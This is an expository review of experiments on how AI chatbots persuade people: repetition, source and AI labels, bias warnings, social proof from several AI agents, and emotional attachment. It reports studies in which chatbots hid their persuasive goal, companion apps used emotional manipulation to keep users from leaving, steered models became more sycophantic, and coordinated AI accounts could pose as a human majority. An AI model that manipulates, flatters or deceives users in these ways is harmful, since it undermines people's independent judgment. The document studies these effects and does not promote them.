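Most research on repetition concerns facts. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, point out that about 55 articles cite a 1989 study as proof that repetition also affects opinions, although that study never tested opinions separately. They ran that test themselves, using statements such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s" and political opinions.

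In the third experiment, 186 people first sorted statements by topic. They later rated repeated statements 0.12 points higher for truth than new ones on a seven-point scale, and the increase was the same for facts, general opinions and political opinions. In the second experiment, 185 people first marked each statement as a fact or an opinion. Repetition still raised truth ratings for facts, but it had no reliable effect on either kind of opinion. Recognising a statement as an opinion may therefore protect people from the effect of repetition, although the two tasks were in separate experiments and people were not randomly assigned to them. If the protection is real, a chatbot may gain more from repeating "the charge is fair" than from repeating "many people think the charge is fair".

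Even the positive result doesn't show that people's values changed. It is unclear what people mean when they call an opinion true, and someone can rate "the charge is fair" slightly higher without giving fairness any more weight.

Studies of moral judgment come closer to measuring attitude change. Effron's *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022) reports seven experiments, with 3,301 participants, in which people judged a misdeed less severely after seeing the same description of it repeatedly. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, reports a study that texted headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to 607 American adults during their daily lives. After 15 days, participants rated the misdeeds they had read about as less unethical than new ones. Vanderbilt University (2023)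 reports that they also rated the repeated headlines as more true, and that each further repetition had a smaller effect on moral judgment.

Repetition can thus strengthen belief in a claim while weakening concern about it. If a chatbot keeps mentioning that the driving charge stops low-paid carers from visiting their patients, residents may become more certain that this happens but less troubled by it, so their support for the charge could rise or fall.

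The comparison between repeated and new misdeeds cannot show whether anyone's values changed. If the headlines had relaxed people's general standard for how companies should behave, people would have judged both kinds of misdeed more leniently by the same amount, and the difference in ratings would not have changed. The experiment shows that people judged particular acts more leniently. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to compare people who received the headlines with people who received none, and ask both groups about unfamiliar cases or trade-offs, such as how much longer a journey they would accept for cleaner air.

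### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The closest AI experiments involve writing assistants that keep suggesting text on one side of an issue. In the first, in 2023, people wrote about social media with help from a language model whose suggestions favoured one opinion. Both their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards moved towards that opinion.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found the same for other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants. People who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions later expressed attitudes closer to the AI's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions influenced people more than pre-written arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not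 prevent the shift.

If the arguments were the same, something about writing with the assistant added to their effect. That could be repetition, since a writer may see the same position in one suggestion after another. The researchers favour self-persuasion, because people in effect write the biased views themselves, and putting a view into one's own words can change what one thinks. The failure of the warnings doesn't help decide between these explanations, because general warnings do little against repetition either.

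*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds a third possibility, that its participants weighed every suggestion sensibly and still ended up with a one-sided set of reasons. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from. They then gave the ideas they accepted their own tone and examples. The study does not claim to establish cause.

One experiment could test all three explanations. Some people would write with biased suggestions, while others would only watch a recording of those suggestions appearing at the same pace. If repetition is the cause, the watchers' attitudes should change as much as the writers'. A third group would argue the same side without an assistant. If their attitudes change as much as the assisted writers' and the watchers' hardly change, self-persuasion is the better explanation. A fourth group would write with equally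 frequent suggestions from both sides, which removes the filter but keeps the writing.

Self-persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either argument-driven or exposure-driven change. Writers may be convinced by the reasons they write down, or they may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, even if the reasons are poor. Varying the strength of the suggested reasons would show which is happening.

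### Why simulated users are not a substitute

Language models simulating users could run the missing chatbot experiments quickly and cheaply. In an encouraging early experiment by Griffin and colleagues, GPT-3 reproduced the human pattern, in which repetition raised ratings of truth but not the other ratings.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models on the same 100 statements. Each model acted as a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements.

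| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

A researcher who used only one of these models could conclude that repetition raises every rating, or that it has no effect on belief. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest Gemma as the closest match to people because its truth ratings rose most. But Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also clearly rose, unlike those of the people Griffin and colleagues tested. The other posts in the feed accounted for a quarter of the variation in ratings, about as much as the statements themselves.

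The 336,000 ratings in this study cannot replace a large human sample. Repeating an identical run gave almost identical answers, so researchers can learn little from the ratings about how people differ. The models also rated the statements with all the feeds still in their input, whereas people who rate a claim a week later depend on what they remember. Larger models might do better, but researchers could only find out by running the experiment with people as well.

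## Testing for the effects of source and social proof

A researcher can isolate a source cue by giving everyone the same message and changing only its stated source. Half the residents would read a case for the driving charge attributed to "a chatbot", and the other half would read the same text attributed to "a traffic engineer". Since the arguments are identical, any difference in support must come from the label and what residents infer from it.

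In a live conversation, people who think they are talking to an engineer may ask different questions and so get different answers, even from the same model with the same instructions. Showing everyone a single written message avoids this problem, but it also stops people from arguing back, and some source labels may change attitudes mainly by changing how much people argue.

### Labels that changed little

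*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test whether debunking by AI works because the speaker is an AI. Each of 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Some people were told they were talking to an AI, others to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no reliable difference between the labels. Instructing the model to sound more human made no reliable difference either.

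Not everyone believed the expert label. When asked at the end, 45 per cent of the participants given that label described the speaker in terms that implied a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If a label affects only the people who believe it, and half the group does, a 4-point effect among believers will appear as a 2-point effect across the whole group. The word "expert" also implied both that the speaker was human and that they had special knowledge. People might defer to experts but dislike being corrected by another person, and these two effects could cancel out.

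In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found that a model's stated nationality had no clear effect on how much it persuaded people. They had 403 Americans debate government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o, introduced either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Attitudes moved about 10 points towards the AI's side, and the label had no reliable effect on the size of this change or on how often people counterargued. Yet before the conversation, people had rated the model labelled Chinese lower for honesty and goodwill, though not for competence. So a label can reduce one kind of trust without measurably reducing persuasion. The experiment could rule out only fairly large effects, since its equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 0.28 standard deviations, which is roughly 5 points, or half the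 average change.

Telling people that a text comes from an AI also seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found this for written messages, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found it for conversations. In the conversation experiment, with 1,500 people in the UK, a chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. But at least 98 per cent of the people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

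Labels do matter for images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed a flood, so the label removes the evidence. Labeling an argument for the driving charge as AI-written doesn't change how good the argument is.

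### A human label that helped

The experiment in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the result of Boissin and colleagues. People with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease. All of them talked to Claude Sonnet 4, but some thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by 13 under the human labels.

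The analysis covered 554 people and excluded 87 who had doubted that they were talking to a human. The researchers could not exclude people from the AI group who would have had the same doubts, because nobody in that group was deceived. About 180 people remained in the human group. If the 87 doubters had changed as much as people in the AI group did, including them would reduce the gap between the labels from 6 points to 4. If they had not changed at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

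Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, where people have more at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. Their participants did rate the speaker as less neutral when it was labeled as AI, but they gave this rating only after the conversation, so persuasion could have affected it. The two experiments also used different human sources, an unnamed expert and a trainee social worker, who probably don't carry the same authority, so the comparisons between human and AI sources are not equivalent.

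### Warnings about bias and intent

Information about a speaker's motives has had larger and more consistent effects than information about what the speaker is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a message saying that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message added details about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a picture of him with a politician from that party.

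Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less (interval 16 to 40). The warning without the details about Altman reduced the change by 23 per cent. Both warnings reduced the change reliably more than a message that mentioned bias without saying which side the bias favoured.

The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28 per cent. The researchers chose people who agreed with a misconception, so some of them would have given a milder answer the second time even without persuasion. If this accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34 per cent.

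To test disclosure of intent, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Attitudes in that group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The disclosure revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which of them reduced the attitude change.

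Even a general warning can have an effect of this size. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent. In the second, also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

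### Why people resist after a warning

A warning can create new resistance, so the 28 per cent may not be the share of the original persuasion that came from trust. Suppose a chatbot moves residents by 10 points entirely through its reasons, and they never think about who built it. A warning might then prompt them to look for objections, which could reduce the change to 7 points even though the source contributed nothing to the original 10.

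A warning could have at least three effects. Residents may lose trust and discount whatever the chatbot tells them. They may scrutinise its reasons more closely, rejecting the weak ones and keeping the strong ones. Or they may counterargue, looking for objections to everything because they want to resist.

DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for signs of these responses in 2,010 of their conversations. They used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and rate which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. This suggests that they did not simply dismiss the chatbot. But people who judge each argument fairly also raise objections, and people who remain unconvinced for some other reason have more reason to keep arguing.

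The other two studies don't settle the matter. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing and rated the chatbot as colder, but they answered these questions after giving their new attitudes. Orchinik and Rand found no reliable fall in trust, but they asked about generative AI as a whole, and someone can trust AI in general but distrust the chatbot that the warning was about.

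A better test would vary the warning and the strength of the reasons independently, and have some residents remember a long number while they read. The table gives invented results for the change in support for the driving charge.

| | Weak reasons | Strong reasons | Strong reasons, remembering a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +5 | +10 | +8 |
| Warning causes lost trust | +2 | +7 | +5 |
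| Warning causes closer scrutiny | +1 | +10 | +8 |
| Warning causes counterarguing | +2 | +7 | +8 |

The chatbot loses 3 points in every column when residents lose trust in it, because discounting a speaker takes little thought. Closer scrutiny makes only the weak reasons less persuasive. Counterarguing makes both kinds of reasons less persuasive, but it takes effort, so a warning that prompts it has no effect on residents who are busy with the number. The warning would have to be short enough for distracted residents to take in, unlike the résumé in Kruglanski and Thompson's experiments.

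Researchers can also vary how long before the conversation they warn people about the chatbot. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a warning works better when some time passes before the message, because people can use that time to think of counterarguments. If a warning works better an hour before the conversation than a minute before it, counterarguing is a likelier explanation than lost trust.

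### Arguing less with an AI

People may also counterargue less because of who they think is speaking. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking either to an AI or to another participant, but an AI instructed to change their minds wrote all the replies. People who thought the speaker was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more.

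In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino proposes that arguing with something that can't change its mind seems pointless. People who don't argue also don't rehearse the reasons for their existing view, so they hold it less firmly.

Three further results support this account. The AI label's advantage shrank when Tomaino and a colleague told people that the AI could be persuaded, and again when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people read a message they could not answer. But telling people that an AI can be persuaded may also make it seem more open-minded, which could affect persuasion in other ways.

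The result may not extend to every human speaker. Boissin and colleagues found no reliable difference between their labels in how often people used words that connect arguments, and Ballot and colleagues found no reliable difference in reported counterarguing. Tomaino compared the AI with a fellow participant, whom people may be more tempted to argue with than an expert or a journalist. Morning exercise is also easier to banter about than a conspiracy.

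Whether the extra persuasion is argument-driven depends on which objections people stop making. Suppose that under a human label, weak reasons move residents by 2 points and strong ones by 8. If residents stop looking for flaws under the AI label, weak reasons should gain the most, and the shifts might become 6 and 9 points. The gap between strong and weak reasons would shrink from 6 points to 3, so more of the change would be exposure-driven even though residents were listening more patiently.

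But residents may instead stop defending a position they had never examined and then respond more to the quality of the reasons they hear, which would give figures of 2 and 11. The extra 3 points would come from combining the label with strong reasons. Tomaino's description of people repeating reasons for their first opinion fits this second case better, but only an experiment that varies argument strength under both labels could decide between the two cases.

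### Evidence or belonging

Social proof is also a cue about people, but it concerns how many hold a view rather than who is presenting it. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways other people's opinions affect us. Under informational influence, we treat their opinions as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, we go along with them to be accepted or to avoid conflict. When a resident hears that most neighbours support the driving charge, she may conclude that the neighbours know something about the traffic, or she may just want to fit in.

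In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer to a simple visual question, and participants went along with it in 37 per cent of trials on average. The distinction is needed because we can't tell from the percentage alone whether participants doubted their eyes or were afraid to stand out.

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people conform to an AI that changes its mind. They assigned 480 Japanese participants to four groups of 120, and in every group an AI persuader encouraged healthier eating over five turns. In three of the groups, a second AI called Yuu took part as another target of persuasion. Yuu was sceptical at first and agreed in the third turn in two of these groups, but never agreed in the other. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

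The table shows how much more or less attitudes changed in the other groups than in the group without Yuu, calculated from the between-group differences that Sasaki and Inaba report. They measured attitudes on a five-point scale.

| Yuu's behaviour | Friendly chat first | Difference from no second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Yes | +0.27 |
| Agreed | No | −0.16 |
| Never agreed | Yes | −0.36 |

After a friendly chat, people's attitudes changed reliably more when Yuu agreed than when it did not, by 0.63 points. But only the condition in the last row differs reliably from having no second AI. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a second AI that doesn't agree makes people harder to persuade than that one that does makes them easier to persuade.

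While unconvinced, Yuu also asked sceptical questions and made counterarguments, so it gave participants more reasons to resist as well as an example to follow. Their acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu agreed, but in the previous two turns it had been lower than in the group without Yuu. Part of the rise may therefore have been a recovery once the objections stopped. A version in which Yuu said only "I agree now" or "I still disagree" would be a cleaner test of social proof.

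### Three tests for social proof

Suppose a chatbot tells some residents that seven in ten of their neighbours support the driving charge, and these residents' support averages 56 out of 100, compared with 50 among residents who hear nothing about their neighbours.

The researcher could invent the majority and later tell residents that it didn't exist. If support then falls to 52, 4 of the 6 points depended on residents still believing in the majority. The other 2 no longer depended on that belief, perhaps because residents had thought of their own reasons why so many people might be in favour. This correction removes both the evidence and the group to fit in with, so it can't separate informational from normative influence. A partial correction could separate them in a study with a real majority. The researcher could reveal that the neighbours in the majority had all relied on a leaflet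 with the wrong traffic figures. Their opinions would lose most of their value as evidence, but they would still be the majority. A fall in support would then suggest informational influence, while unchanged support would suggest normative influence.

Another test compares private with public answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), which studies conformity among AI systems, names three conditions that strengthen normative influence in humans: answering in public, facing evaluation afterwards and expecting the relationship to continue. If hearing about the majority adds 6 points when neighbours will see the answers and 2 when nobody will, the wish to fit in probably explains the 4-point difference. The 2 points found in private need not come from informational influence, because people can want to resemble their neighbours even when nobody sees their answers.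 To test for conformity to a chatbot, one group could answer in the chat and the other on a form that the chatbot can't read.

The third test varies whether opinions are independent or copied. Suppose each neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the charge will cut traffic, and both outcomes seem equally likely beforehand. One favourable opinion makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Five independent ones make them 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If four of the five neighbours copied the first, the probability stays at 60 per cent. Residents who treat opinions as evidence should therefore respond much more to five independent neighbours than to one neighbour and four who copied. If they respond equally even when they know about the copying, they are either counting opinions without considering their independence or trying to fit in.

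### Many accounts and one model

Copying matters particularly with AI, because one operator can run any number of accounts on the same model. Most experiments so far have used small groups that participants knew to be artificial. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, before and after advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. People relied too heavily on the advice when the advisers largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

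Tsuchiya and Baba randomised the number of advisers but not how far they agreed, which depended on the case. Unanimous cases may have differed from the others in ways that made people more willing to follow advice. Each adviser also gave an explanation, so people who saw a larger majority also saw more reasons to agree with it.

These were predictions with a right answer, and people may respond differently to political questions. Tsuchiya and Baba describe an earlier study of social issues that suggested people did not see agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability, because they regarded the agents as mere tools for computation or search. The agents could still shift opinions through a sense of belonging, although larger groups sometimes provoked resistance.

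Orchinik and Rand cite *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2025 paper by Schroeder and colleagues, among the warnings that AI persuasion could erode democratic norms. In the worst case, thousands of coordinated accounts would pass as ordinary citizens and make a fringe view look like the majority's. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of deception. They show that people sometimes follow a few AIs that agree with each other, but we can't infer from this how people would respond to a crowd they believed was human.

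A researcher could test part of this on a closed copy of a discussion site, with participants who had consented to a study involving deception. One group would read twenty comments in favour of the driving charge from twenty accounts, and another the same comments from a single account. The reasons and the amount of repetition would be the same, so any difference would come from the apparent number of supporters. A third group would see the twenty accounts and learn that one model wrote all the comments. If people in this group still shifted their views more than those who saw a single account, exposing a swarm would not be enough to undo its influence.

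## Testing for the effect of emotional attachment

Researchers can't assign emotional attachment directly, as they can a label on a message, and it takes weeks to form. They can assign participants a chatbot that people are more likely to grow attached to, but they then have to check whether attachment formed and what else changed with it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 2,028 UK adults that used a steering vector to vary how much a language model sought a relationship with the user. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list, which researchers add to those numbers partway through to change how the model writes. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship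 with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the model (Llama-3.1-70B) was at its warmest. It joked, displayed emotion, made personal disclosures and claimed lived experience. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions could have produced similar styles, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25, although that test used strengths of ±1.5, which are outside the range used in the trial.

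Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

### Measuring attachment

The table shows the average difference between people who used the warm versions (λ above 0) and people who used the cold ones (λ below 0) across four weekly surveys, on scales from 0 to 100.

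| Measure | What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and using its information or advice | +2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

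Separation distress is the measure closest to the definition of attachment. The reliance score is a poor way to tell whether arguments or exposure changed someone's attitude, because someone persuaded by good arguments would also report using the AI's information. Self-disclosure averaged 68 across all versions, so people were fairly comfortable confiding even in a cold chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment through behaviour as well as ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. Of those who had talked to the AI for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (66 against 36).

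A goodbye can also be politeness. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation. Politeness alone would not explain that difference, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups did not differ reliably overall.

Staying longer in a conversation is even weaker evidence of attachment. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a chatbot responded to people's goodbyes by hinting that they were about to miss something. People then stayed longer and wrote more, whether they had talked to it for 5 minutes or 15. Curiosity would explain this as well as attachment would.

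Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at 0.28. An experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would therefore miss the versions people grow most attached to, which are also closer in warmth to the chatbots people use.

### Liking a chatbot and missing it

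In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained some. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, but that was true of every group, so it can't explain the difference between warm and cold.

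Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking and their distress rose or fell over the month. Distress rose while liking fell for 23 per cent, and distress fell while liking rose for 14 per cent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so these groups include people whose feelings hardly changed. Still, a researcher who measured only liking would have misjudged attachment in more than a third of the participants. Walter's finding that enjoyment did not drive persuasion is therefore not a test of whether attachment did.

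The opposite trends in liking and attachment also offer a way to separate their effects. In the driving charge example, a researcher could randomly assign residents to hear the case for the charge in the first week or the fourth. A warm chatbot's advantage over a cold one should be smaller in the fourth week if it persuades people because they like it, and larger if it persuades them because they are attached to it.

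### Why more people thought AI was conscious

The trial also changed participants' beliefs about AI consciousness. At the end of the month, they rated whether AI assistants are actually conscious, feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, get upset at insults and are pleased by thanks. People who had talked to the warm versions scored 4.93 points higher than people who had talked to the cold ones. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.88 points and not reliable. When participants rated only how conscious AI *seems*, the difference after a month was 11 points.

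Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief forms only after repeated contact. This is plausible, but people in the single-contact trial answered a month after their conversation, while the others answered on the last day of their conversations, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded. Because nobody answered these questions beforehand, the 4.93-point gap could mean that warm chatbots raised the belief, that cold ones lowered it, or both.

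At least three mechanisms could have produced the gap. People who had grown attached may have wanted to believe that the AI could return their feelings. They may have heard it mention its feelings so often that the idea became familiar, as in the illusory truth effect. Or they may have drawn an inference from what it told them, since the vector made it claim emotions and lived experience, among other things.

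The dose curves are some evidence against attachment as the main cause of belief in AI consciousness. Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, while the belief rose in a roughly straight line. If attachment were the main cause, the belief should also have been weaker at 1 than at 0.5. This is only suggestive, because Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the two curves differ.

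People can also judge a chatbot conscious without any relationship with it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which participants read conversation samples and rated how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. They gave higher ratings when the chatbot reflected on its own thinking or displayed emotion, and lower ratings when it displayed knowledge. These readers had no bond with the chatbot and had not spent weeks hearing its claims, so inference is the natural explanation for their ratings, though a month of daily conversation could still add to its effect.

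Ordinary chat logs can't separate these explanations, because the most attached users also see the most claims of sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied users who had come to believe their chatbots were sentient, and found that a chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest.

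*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes varying such first-person signs independently of the system's other features. A researcher would make a chatbot either warm or neutral, and have it either claim to have feelings or deny having them. Over a month, some participants would hear the claim or denial once and others every day. All of them would report their attitudes on the last day and again a month later.

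- If the claims raise belief equally in warm and neutral chatbots, and once is enough, people are drawing an inference.
- If belief grows with the number of times people hear the claim, repetition contributes.
- If a warm chatbot raises belief even while denying that it has feelings, attachment becomes a stronger candidate, although people might also take the warmth itself as evidence.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme version of the last case, the "anti-Garland test". An AI passes if it keeps telling a user that it isn't conscious, but the user concludes that it is conscious and lying.

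The inference would need a qualification before it could be called argument-driven. A user who takes the chatbot's word is relying on a source cue. One who is convinced by its description of an inner life is responding to content, but that content is poor evidence, since Kirk and colleagues could make it stronger or weaker by changing a number. Some answers may not express a belief at all. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that people who call a chatbot conscious may be speaking figuratively or doing something close to make-believe.

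### What else a warm chatbot changes

The warm and cold versions differed in more than the attachment they produced. Among people whose chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations, those with warm versions rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with cold ones, although neither was personalised. People also saw the warm versions as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points.

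The vector also changed what the model told people. On a standard test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, the model's score rose from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. So if a warm chatbot changes attitudes more than a cold one, attachment is only one possible reason. People may think the warm chatbot's advice was tailored to them, or the chatbot may give them a different selection of facts.

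*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026) describes the third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. It had 1,183 participants and separated validation from facts by using two versions of each kind of chatbot. One version gave facts for its side, and the other only validated the person or only disagreed.

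The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the chatbot enjoyable. This is evidence that the chatbot changed attitudes through its content rather than by being pleasant. But as with the biased writing assistants, a one-sided selection of facts can mislead even people who weigh every fact fairly.

Approval can matter more when people ask about their own behaviour, where it is itself an answer to the question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which one interaction with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. The Decoder reports that a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on these judgments compared with a neutral, machine-like one.

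Warmth did not make the assistant more persuasive in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) either. In that experiment, 407 people dealt with a fictional scenario while an assistant argued against expert recommendations. The most persuasive version was neutral and did not tailor its message to the person's interests. But all of these studies tested brief encounters, so they can't show how the same warmth affects people after a month.

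### Longer trials

One trial did find a change in preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They asked participants before and after the trial whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
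|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Daily contact alone can't have caused the shift, since people who kept to non-personal topics had as much contact and did not change. The groups started further apart than would usually happen by chance (31.6 against 20.2 per cent), perhaps because different kinds of people dropped out of each. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

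Attachment could explain the shift, but so could the experience of talking to the AI. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people described an emotional event for five minutes to an AI or to a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70 per cent would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Five minutes is hardly long enough to form a bond, but people rated the AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, which gave them a reason to choose it again.

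The effect of attachment is harder to isolate in other trials. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on whether the chatbot knew anything about them. Because attachment tends to grow with repeated contact, an experiment on attachment has to give every group the same amount of contact.

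Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Chatting had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. A mediation analysis suggested that people who more strongly wanted company saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and that people who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their social lives.

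But neither link in that chain was tested with random assignment, so loneliness, for example, could explain both the humanlike impression and the reported effect. The outcome measure was also people's own estimate of the chatbot's influence, and it counted both helpful and harmful effects.

### The missing experiment

None of these trials shows whether attachment makes people easier to persuade about other things. Kirk and colleagues had their chatbots discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with participants each week, but left the results for a separate paper. Even with those results, the effect of attachment will be hard to separate from the effect of the arguments, because the vector that built the attachment also shaped how the chatbot argued.

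A cleaner experiment would build the attachment first. For four weeks, residents would talk about their daily lives with either a moderately warm chatbot or a cold one, and neither would mention traffic or air quality. In the fifth week, the chatbot would argue that clean air should come before cheap driving. It would give weak reasons to a random half of each group and strong reasons to the rest, using text written in advance. The table shows invented results for the change in how much weight residents give to clean air.

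| Role of attachment | Cold, weak reasons | Cold, strong reasons | Warm, weak reasons | Warm, strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely accompanies argument | +2 | +8 | +2 | +8 |
| Adds its own effect | +2 | +8 | +5 | +11 |
| Amplifies argument | +2 | +8 | +2 | +12 |
| Replaces argument | +2 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

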